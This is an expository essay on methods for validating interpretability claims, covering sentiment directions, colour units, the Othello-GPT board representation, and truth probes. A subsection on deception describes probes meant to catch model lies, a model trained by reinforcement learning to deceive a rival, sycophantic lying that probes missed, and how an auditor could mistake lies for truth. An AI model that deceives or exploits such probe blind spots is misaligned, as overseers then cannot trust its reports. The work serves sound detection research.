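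Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used more independent data. They used texts that people had labelled with eight emotions, such as joy and disgust, to find a direction for each emotion in two small Qwen models. They chose the layer without using sentiment labels. A classifier given only a tweet's eight emotion scores then predicted whether the tweet was positive or negative with 89 per cent accuracy in the smaller model and 91 per cent in the larger. This is better evidence than five fits to one list of adjectives because the directions came from a different dataset with different labels.

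The interventions gave weaker support. Khan and colleagues compared the accuracy lost by removing the emotion directions with the accuracy lost by removing random directions, adjusted so that both removals changed the activation by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by an extra 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger, or about 14 and 7 more errors in 600 tweets. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both kinds of evidence indicate that the directions carry information about sentiment, but they provide little evidence that the models depend on those directions.

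For the concept of truth, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of the same sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to give false answers about whether statements were true. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction matched a truth probe. The other used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affected the choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, but the rank correlation across all features was only 0.10.

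Removing the small set of features that appeared in both rankings changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed about 1 per cent. These results don't establish that agreement between methods is useful, because the gradient ranking already selects features that affect the answer. To show that agreement adds something, removing the shared features would also have to change more answers than removing an equal number of features that only the gradient ranking picked.

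Mechanistic Validity compares a structural method with a causal one in two cases. For the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, it estimates a Jaccard index of about 0.67 between the heads found by swapping and those found by classifying weights. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits found from the weights and by a gradient method had almost no overlap.

### When methods disagree

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that disagreement between methods is common and that defenders of robustness have little to say about it. His example in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) is research on how influenza spreads, where different kinds of study supported different answers. Wimsatt's advice is easy to follow when methods agree, but when they disagree there is no general rule for how much weight each should get, and two reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same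 evidence.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of circuits, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would file the same description of how a model works, as European law might require. Mahale listed seven choices analysts must make, such as how to remove a component and how to measure the damage, and took every option from published software. The plan, fixed in advance, covered the name-copying task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 produced a circuit.

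The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that the behaviour arises in many components in the early layers, and the next most common (28 per cent) was that it arises in a few components in the late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. When their circuits were the same size, two analyses disagreed 27 per cent of the time even about whether the behaviour arose mainly in early, middle or late layers.

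The discovery methods in this study all used gradients. Related methods should agree more easily than unrelated ones, so their disagreement is more worrying than disagreement between a probe and a swap would be. Still, the circuits' average overlap was about 45 times what chance would give, and circuits of a given size led to more consistent statements than random sets did. The study covers only one model and one task.

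Different sets of components may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

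Mahale considered this explanation but found that it didn't fit, because the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two results are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also found several good circuits with little overlap for the same task, using three other discovery methods. When circuits overlap little, researchers should therefore test whether each circuit can do what the other does before concluding that one of the methods is wrong.

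Stegenga's objection has a partial answer when researchers know how often each method errs. With the error rates used earlier, a claim that passes one test and fails an independent one has a probability of

0.27 × 0.10 / (0.27 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.80) = 0.027 / 0.139 ≈ 0.19.

This probability is lower than the initial 0.30, because true claims rarely fail such a test. Suppose instead that the second test is much less sensitive, passing only 30 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. Failing it would then lower the probability only from 0.66 to 0.59. Researchers can estimate these rates using positive controls and null models, rather than weighing the methods by taste. But the estimates come from small networks and planted signals, and may not hold for the model in question. Stegenga's point applies to the remaining uncertainty.

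Some disagreements between methods disappear once the claim is more precise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that probes and swaps estimate different things. If a probe finds sentiment and a sound intervention finds no effect, the researcher can keep the claim that sentiment is decodable and drop the claim that the network uses it. Arad and colleagues (2025), cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that the features that best detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that best control it in the output. If this is common, a probe and a steering experiment will often pick different directions without either being wrong.

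Researchers can also look for the cause of a disagreement by changing one choice at a time. When Mahale held the measure of damage constant, the rate of conflicting statements fell from 73 to 59 per cent, a larger drop than for any other single choice. That rate was still too high for the statements to be relied on. An honest report of such results includes every method's answer, not only the one that fits the claim.

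### Other seeds and other models

Repeating an analysis with a new random seed tests reliability but adds little convergent evidence, because the same method on the same data usually produces the same systematic error. In Mahale's study, where the seed determined which prompts the analysis used, holding the seed constant reduced the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points. Almost all the disagreement came from choices that a single analyst would have kept the same in every run.

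Finding the direction in several separately trained models is more useful because it makes an accident of one network less likely. It also supports the broader claim that models of this kind tend to represent sentiment along a line. But it doesn't rule out that the probes are partly detecting politeness. If polite wording and favourable verdicts go together in all the models' training text and in the reviews the researcher used for the probes, every probe can learn the same mixture. Agreement would be stronger evidence if some of the models had been trained on text in which rude praise was common.

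The cosine between a direction in one model's activation space and a direction in another's is meaningless, because the axes of the two spaces are unrelated and the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers can instead correlate the two directions' scores on the same reviews, or compare the directions after fitting a map between the spaces and testing it on new reviews.

Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internal structure. Cifuentes (2026) studied this mathematically in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, using systems that take in actions, update a hidden state and produce outputs. For example, a system that prints 0 and 1 alternately needs only two states, but another could do the same by cycling through four. Merging the four in pairs gives the two-state system. Cifuentes proved that systems with identical behaviour may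 have no such common simplification, even an approximate one. However, a common simplification does exist for an important class of systems that store their state as a vector and have no unnecessary dimensions. If two of these systems behave almost alike, both map approximately onto the same minimal system, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.

In this work, the resemblance between language models and the second class is assumed rather than shown. If they do resemble it, two models that respond to customers in nearly the same way should share some structure, and failing to find the sentiment direction in the second model would be a reason to re-examine the first. If they don't, one model may represent sentiment along a single direction while another represents praise and complaint separately, so a claim about either model has to rest on evidence from that model.

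## Three published claims judged by the criteria

Researchers have tested a few claims much more thoroughly than the sentiment direction. One is that single units in image networks detect particular colours. Another is that a network trained only on lists of Othello moves represents the board. The most contested is that language models represent whether a statement is true. A researcher can paint a colour on a plain background and work out an Othello board from the moves, but can't produce a true statement without also choosing its words, its topic and a reason for saying it.

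### Units that respond to colour

Some units in image networks respond more strongly to pictures that contain a certain colour, and researchers have usually found them by calculating an index. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) starts from a picture that summarizes what activates a unit and finds the main direction in which the picture's colours vary. The index is the angle between that direction and the axis from dark to light, so a summary picture in shades of grey has an index of zero. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) uses another version of the index to study CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. It takes the 100 image patches that activate a unit most, turns them grey and measures how far the activation falls.

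A high index doesn't show that a unit is a colour detector, because a unit that detects ripe bananas would also respond less to grey ones. Starting from the patches that activate a unit most strongly also hides part of what it does. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for orange, 9 for blue and 2 for everything else. If the collection contains plenty of orange, the top 100 patches will all be orange and the researcher will miss the response to blue. A unit whose activation falls when green appears is even harder to identify, since its top patches lack green but also lack countless other things.

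*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demanded that an interpretation satisfy three criteria at once, which it calls completeness, falsifiability and relevance. Its protocol combined four kinds of test:

- Synthetic images let the experimenter vary colour while holding shape and texture fixed, which a photograph of a banana doesn't allow.
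- Sorting natural images shows whether a response found with artificial pictures also holds for photographs.
- Changes to the input, such as recolouring part of a picture, can show that colour causes the response and doesn't merely accompany it.
- Ablation removes the unit and measures what the network loses.

According to the paper, five units from ResNet50 and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32) satisfied all three criteria. Vision transformers cut a picture into squares and process them much as a language model processes words. Some of the five units become more active for one region of the spectrum. Others are bimodal, responding to two separate regions, or inhibitory, becoming less active when their colour appears. A list of top patches is most likely to miss these two types, so including them is a real improvement on the indices.

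The paper's abstract reports the verdicts but not the thresholds or effect sizes, which affect how severe the tests were. For example, ablating an "orange" unit gives much stronger evidence that it represents oranges if the network starts to confuse oranges with lemons than if it gets slightly worse at everything.

The paper concludes that people can understand a single unit under strict standards. Five good examples are more than enough to support this, since one would do. They don't show how many of the colour units in earlier studies would meet those standards. They also don't show that a network stores its information about orange in one place, because other units may respond to the same colour and take over when one is missing.

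### An Othello board worked out from the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares the players chose, so a reader has to follow every flip to know a disc's colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorized games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

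They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Trained network | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Non-linear, with two layers | 1.7% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a non-linear form. Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the claim of non-linearity in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

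A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them. Suppose the network uses a single direction to store whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A high value then means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black will work poorly across the whole game. A non-linear probe can multiply this value by whose turn it is to get the colour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that Li and colleagues' probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. On this account, the probe did convert ownership to colour, but it didn't have to work out which discs had been flipped.

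The comparison with chance also needed repair. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe scored only 34 to 37 per cent on a random network. But guessing each square's commonest state at that point in the game scores 61.8 per cent, so a probe that does worse isn't much of a null model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets a harder standard by asking how well simple facts about the input predict the target. This gives a floor. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the whole input, which for Othello is 100 per cent because the moves determine the board. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

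(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg's floor for Othello, which uses only which player placed each disc and ignores flips, reaches 80 per cent accuracy. The linear black-or-white probe scores 74 per cent. The share of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy that it recovers is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With Garg's decoders, a non-linear probe recovers 45 per cent of the gap. The linear "mine or yours" probe recovers 92 per cent of the gap above a floor of 81 per cent, which is hard to explain unless the network computes the flips.

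### Editing the board

Both teams then tested whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until their probe decoded a board with one square changed, then ran the later layers. If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top N and any legal moves left out. Half of their 2,000 test cases used altered boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit in one step, by adding a single direction to the activations.

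| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a square, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, board unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

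The experiment compares edits only with no edit. A stricter design would also include equally large edits in control directions, but their absence matters less than usual here because a random disturbance is very unlikely to produce the exact set of moves that one altered square makes legal. The results on unreachable boards are also evidence against the idea that the network looks up positions similar to ones it has seen.

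The edits create false board states, and the network then makes the mistakes expected from those states. It is still unclear whether its natural mistakes have the same cause. About one in 10,000 of its top predictions is an illegal move, and a researcher could check whether the probes show a wrong board in those cases and whether correcting the board corrects the move.

Li and colleagues found that the layer after the first edit often restored the disc's true colour, apparently from information about earlier moves, so they had to repeat the edit at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. A claim that names one direction in one layer is therefore too narrow, and it would be more accurate to name a family of directions across several layers.

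The weights support the claim best for empty squares. A square is empty until someone plays on it, so the network can identify empty squares from the list of moves alone. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the first layer's attention heads write about a move and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The cosine similarity averaged −0.86, close to the −1 expected if the heads write "not empty". The probe's accuracy on empty squares rose from 76.8 per cent before those heads to 98.9 per cent after them. Other heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the network tracking "mine" and "yours".

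The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct and the first at which all the predicted moves were. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, which one wouldn't expect if the network always worked them out from the board. This became more common towards the end, and it still happened when only 90 per cent of the squares had to be correct. When few squares are empty, a cruder rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But edits to the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use the board then as well.

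### A bag of local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research programme, argues that the network probably applies many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule is often right, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. People often call the Othello result evidence of a "world model", which suggests instead that the network follows the rules of the game.

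The researchers also studied how the network gets from the board to the moves. An Othello move is legal because of a pattern, such as a line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the end, and there are 1,036 such patterns. The researchers found 610 neurons that were each active almost exactly when one of a small group of patterns was present, and every pattern in a neuron's group made the same move legal. Such neurons in three layers covered 75 per cent of the patterns. Removing one from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average and changed that of other moves by 0.03 per cent. Removing one from the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent, so the neurons there had been making their moves less likely. The researchers suggest that this helps the network to spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves.

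These findings challenge the claim that the network runs a short Othello algorithm, but not the claim that it represents the board, since the local rules are a proposed account of how the network computes and uses the board. The researchers say they can't rule out that a short algorithm exists alongside the rules.

Othello-GPT's architecture gives a reason to expect something like a bag of rules. As a reader points out in a comment on the report, the network can't update the board after each move and start the next move from the result, as a person does, because a finished board exists only in its later layers, which the early layers processing the next move can't read. It has to compute each board largely afresh from the list of moves, in eight layers. Someone who rejected the board claim because the network doesn't update move by move would be requiring something it can't do.

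Work since then has mostly added detail. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe which board conditions activate single neurons, replacing much of the manual search. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work from one small network to models from seven families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, trained on the game. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) observes that the usual probes treat every square separately, although a square and the owner of its disc are distinct concepts. If the network combined these concepts systematically, the direction for "mine on E6" would share one part with "mine on A1" and another with "yours on E6". A claim about that shared structure would be simpler than a list of directions for 64 squares.

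### True statements and statements without "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported that probes could separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Their statements included "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". In a 2024 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve, even though the probes had some training on other negated statements.

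In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe this failure and draw from it four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy. The decoded values should be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later.
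- Coherence. If "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" should score low. Rewording a statement shouldn't change its score, and the same method should work on statements joined by "and".
- Uniformity. The same way of decoding should work for cities, numbers and everything else. If truth lies at one end of a line for cities and at the other end for numbers, that counts as two ways of decoding.
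- Use. The model should rely on the state as one relies on a belief. If an edit makes the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it might advise someone to take a newspaper out into the rain.

Accuracy alone is too weak because researchers can measure it only on statements whose answers are settled. On those statements, it can't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by scientists". Researchers can test coherence even when the answers are unknown. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to train probes in 2022. Levinstein and Herrmann found these probes fragile too, and argued that many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are just as coherent.

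Uniformity is the most debatable of the four criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, since a representation that had to be found again for each topic would be little help in finding out what a model believes. They accept that a model might track truth in different ways for different topics, and that better methods could make such a scattered representation usable. A model that failed this criterion might therefore still have beliefs, and the failure would be due partly to the limits of our methods.

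The standards overlap with Harding's criteria. Accuracy corresponds to her information criterion, and the standards omit a separate misrepresentation condition as unnecessary, because anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong value. Use is harder to test for truth than for grammatical number. A researcher who edits a model's representation of a subject from singular to plural knows which verb form to expect. But true beliefs help a model both to inform and to deceive, and these aims produce opposite answers, so a researcher who doesn't know the model's aim can't predict the effect of editing its representation of truth.

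### Negation and new subjects

Later tests of probes deliberately use different kinds of statements for training and testing. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a probe trained on one set of statements often worked on others. Garg measured how much of this the wording alone could explain by training classifiers on fragments of the text. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, these classifiers were 97 to 99 per cent accurate, presumably because a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe's accuracy on those sets is therefore no evidence about the model. But a text classifier trained on the number sets and tested on Spanish–English translations was right only 49 per cent of the time, while the published probes reached 97. In a similar test on negated translations, the text classifier scored 50 per cent and the probes 96 to 99.

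*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements without "not" were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked the false statements above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers generalized well to negation.

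An AUROC of 0 is informative, because a probe that had learned nothing relevant would score 0.5. We would see this pattern if the early layers recorded whether the words of a statement belong together. Penguins and flying don't, so "Penguins can fly", which is false, and "Penguins cannot fly", which is true, would both get low scores. The algebra is the same as for the Othello discs. If a is 1 when the words belong together and −1 when they don't, and n is −1 when the statement contains "not" and 1 otherwise, then truth is a × n. If n is always 1 in the training data, the probe can't distinguish a from truth. A sentiment probe could have the same problem if its training reviews contained no phrases like "not good".

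Probes for truth transfer more easily to new subjects than to new reasons for speaking. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, and each probe worked on the other types. But the probes transferred to only some existing tests of honesty. They failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and another kind that the paper calls expectation-inverted. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists in the sense that a single direction fits the available data. Testing whether it is more general than that would require a kind of lie left out of the training.

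The paper also compared models before and after they were trained as chat assistants. In the chat models, the direction for sycophantic lying was less similar to the directions for other types of truth, and probes transferred less well between them. A claim about how a base model represents truth therefore can't be assumed to hold for the assistant built from it.

### Deception

Researchers would most like to use truth probes to detect when a model outputs something it represents as false. In *Rift* (2026), a probe of a small Qwen model, trained on honest and false answers to 12 history questions, perfectly separated lies from honest answers in geography and science. But the lies followed the same template in every subject. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template and proposes training on one format of deception and testing on another.

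*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows what can happen when the situation changes as well as the subject. In its task, a model knows a secret bit and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite. When the bit is 1, a probe could be tracking either of these:

| | Talking to an ally | Talking to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| The answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |

The true answer and the prescribed answer are identical in every conversation with an ally, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. On conversations with rivals, these "truth" probes scored near zero, as they would if they tracked the prescribed answer. An auditor who relied on one would classify the model's lies as true. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth, even from a model that had learned to deceive through reinforcement learning.

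The paper claims only decodability, not belief or use, which is wise because its steering experiment failed. Other studies offer better but narrow evidence of use. Marks and Tegmark edited the supposed truth direction and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed when they asked a model to judge a statement. In a late layer, a direction that only prepared the model to output "True" could pass that test. Tiwari and colleagues changed some of a model's true-or-false answers by removing features linked to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example requires more than either experiment showed, because a belief about umbrellas should affect advice about the weather even when nobody asks whether a statement is true.

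### The three claims side by side

| Criterion | Colour units | Othello board | Truth of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Met. Each claim concerns one unit and one or two regions of the spectrum. | Met since "mine or yours" replaced black and white. | Met for narrow claims about one layer and type of statement. Not met by "the truth direction". |
| Condition of refutation | Reported as met. The abstract gives no thresholds. | Partly met. The rules of Othello fix the predicted moves, but nobody set a pass mark. | Partly met. Negation refuted the early claims, but the critics proposed the test. |
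| Better than chance | Not reported in the abstract. | Met, against random networks and against a floor that ignores flips. | Met for transfer to translations. Failed on comparisons of numbers. |
| Rival concepts excluded | Partly met. The protocol can separate colour from objects. | Largely met. Who placed a disc doesn't explain the scores. | Failed by probes that tracked word association or the prescribed answer. Middle layers and mixed training do better. |
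| Evidence of use | Reported as met, through ablation. | Met, though late in the game the network also has another route. | Partly met for true-or-false answers. Steering failed in conversations with rivals. |
| Minimality | Partly met. One unit is small, but others may duplicate it. | Largely untested. Edits work only across several layers. | Largely untested. |
| Structural plausibility | Partly met. The three types of response are simple for a unit to produce. | Largely met, most clearly for empty squares. | Open. The arrangement changes with the layer, the type of lie and later training. |
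| Independent methods | Partly met, with four kinds of test on the same units. | Met by probes, edits and weights. | Partly met. Many of the probes share labels or templates. |
| Strongest wording earned | "These five units respond selectively to particular colours, and removing them affects the network." | "Othello-GPT represents which discs belong to the player about to move, and uses this to predict legal moves." | "In some middle layers, a linear probe can recover whether a simple factual statement is true, including negated statements and some new subjects." |

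## Which criteria should be mandatory

None of these three claims meets all eight criteria, although researchers have studied them far more closely than most. Requiring every criterion would therefore rule out almost all claims about what networks represent. The retailer still needs some mandatory criteria to justify rejecting a "sentiment" direction that tracks politeness. Several groups have proposed which criteria to require, and they disagree partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

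### A framework written for circuits

The most detailed proposal is Mechanistic Validity, the website that supplied the formula for a refutation condition. Its specification dates from May 2026, and the pages that set out the framework are unsigned. They cover claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M", and sort the questions about such a claim into five types of validity:

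- Construct: is the thing named a coherent entity?
- Internal: does it cause the behaviour?
- External: does the finding hold for other prompts and models?
- Measurement: are the numbers reliable?
- Interpretive: does the wording match the evidence?

Five of the roughly 27 criteria are for construct validity: falsifiability, structural plausibility, task specificity, minimality and convergent validity. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* makes falsifiability a precondition, so a claim can't rise above the lowest verdict, "Proposed", unless the researchers stated what would refute it before they collected the evidence.

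Task specificity means that a circuit should work better on the task where researchers found it than on a related one. If F(C, T) measures how well circuit C reproduces the model's behaviour on task T, the selectivity ratio is

S = (F(C, original task) − F(C, related task)) / F(C, original task).

A circuit that scores 0.80 on answering customers and 0.20 on subject–verb agreement has a ratio of 0.75, which is above the site's threshold of 0.5 for a strong result. A ratio near zero suggests that the circuit contains general components that many tasks require.

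This criterion suits circuits better than representations. A model might use its representation of sentiment to answer customers, guess star ratings and summarize reviews. If the sentiment direction matters equally for all three tasks, the score S is zero, even though a real representation of sentiment should be useful for more than one task. For representations, the score should measure how specific the direction is to one concept, regardless of how many tasks use that concept.

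Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* ranks the possible conclusions from weakest to strongest. A "proposed" claim needs only a defined construct, a testable prediction and a measurement, so most probing results belong in this category. A claim becomes "causally suggestive" if removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing random components of the same size does. "Mechanistically supported" also requires evidence that the component is sufficient and specific, and "triangulated" requires independent methods to agree. "Validated" requires a complete account within a stated scope. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives that verdict to an explanation of how a toy network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face.

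The framework deliberately has no overall score. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* explains that two circuits with the same score can have quite different weaknesses, and that extra evidence of one kind shouldn't make up for a lack of another. A verdict is instead a sentence in a fixed form. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires this sentence to name any type of validity that the evidence doesn't address. For the sentiment direction, it might read: "This direction affects the tone of replies to kettle reviews in the retailer's model: causally suggestive; external validity unaddressed."

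That last clause is the most useful part of the framework, because the retailer can learn from it what nobody has checked. The ladder is less useful because its verdict depends only on the weakest type of validity. A claim with one serious gap can therefore get the same label as a claim with four, and people will probably quote the label.

Mechanistic Validity stipulates its thresholds and offers little evidence that they separate true claims from false ones. For example, a name-copying head needs a copying score above 0.5, each part of a circuit must contribute at least 2 percentage points of performance, and two methods must reach a Jaccard index of at least 0.5.

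The precondition also conflicts with the site's verdicts. If no published circuit paper has stated a quantitative condition in advance, as the specification assumes, every circuit claim should still be at Proposed. The case studies seem to follow the looser wording in *Verdicts*, which requires at least one testable consequence but no threshold stated in advance.

### Standards tied to a purpose

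Some shorter lists justify each requirement by how people want to use the result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An engineer who wants to repair a fault needs a falsifiable claim about its cause, since a repair aimed at the wrong cause won't work. Someone looking for bad reasoning behind acceptable answers needs a method that finds the same mechanism each time. A developer who wants to know what will go wrong after release needs predictions.

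Lee and colleagues' main example of reproducibility is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English doesn't give the doctor's gender, but the Spanish makes the doctor a man. Suppose a particular neuron controls the masculine "el", and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could be responding to the profession, in which case the model is guessing gender from someone's job, or to explicit statements that the person is a man, which would be harmless. Only new sentences in which profession and gender don't coincide can show which it is. Reproducibility in this sense therefore requires ruling out rival concepts as well as getting the same answer on a second run.

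Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* is stricter about prediction. It requires researchers to register their predictions before anyone generates the test data, then test them blind on held-out models. Interventions and tests on unfamiliar inputs come next.

### An audit of ten papers

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, asks for disclosure rather than a particular result. It follows economics, where researchers are expected to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which their data would reveal a cause. For instance, researchers who swap activations assume that the swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and those who delete a concept assume that no copy is left. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind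 it, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including the name-copying study by Wang and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None contained a falsifiability test by their standard, though three had a partial substitute. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions needed to interpret it that way, and another three did this in part. The two that did separate them, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were both critiques of other people's methods.

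Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts aren't estimates for the whole field. A second audit had two coders and 30 papers, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details. Its main finding, that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, is nearly worthless because an abstract wouldn't normally show such a section. The coders also agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how much a paper disclosed (kappa 0.26).

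Even so, a requirement to disclose assumptions is hard to oppose, because disclosure takes only a few paragraphs and anyone making a true claim can comply. Since people making false claims can comply too, someone still has to use the listed assumptions to test the claim.

### Guidelines, questions and virtues

Two peer-reviewed studies of the same kind of small network gave incompatible accounts of how it worked. A third study found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that outsiders can't be expected to sort out this kind of confusion. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and objections, which the field would gradually use to develop guidelines for auditors. The guidelines would set minimal requirements and stay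 open to revision. Lan and colleagues don't want them used as a test of correctness, because a study that meets them all may look more rigorous than it is.

A fixed list of criteria can also put questions in the wrong order. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the question of how far a finding depends on the way it was measured. Its other five questions are what the right object to study is, whether the network uses the information, what job the part does, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same when conditions change. Researchers may take these five in any order and return to them.

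The effect of disabling a component doesn't reveal its normal function, as an example from Hu and colleagues shows. Silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs its singing, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream. Similarly, if deleting the sentiment direction spoils a reply, the deletion may have disrupted later layers. Hu and colleagues would have the researcher predict which quantities should change, which should stay the same, and when.

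Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, separate what makes an explanation admissible from what makes it better than a competitor. To be admissible, it must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain and be falsifiable. People can then choose between admissible explanations by comparing their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The most important virtues for this choice are simplicity, success on new data (which they call fruitfulness) and being hard to vary.

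An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

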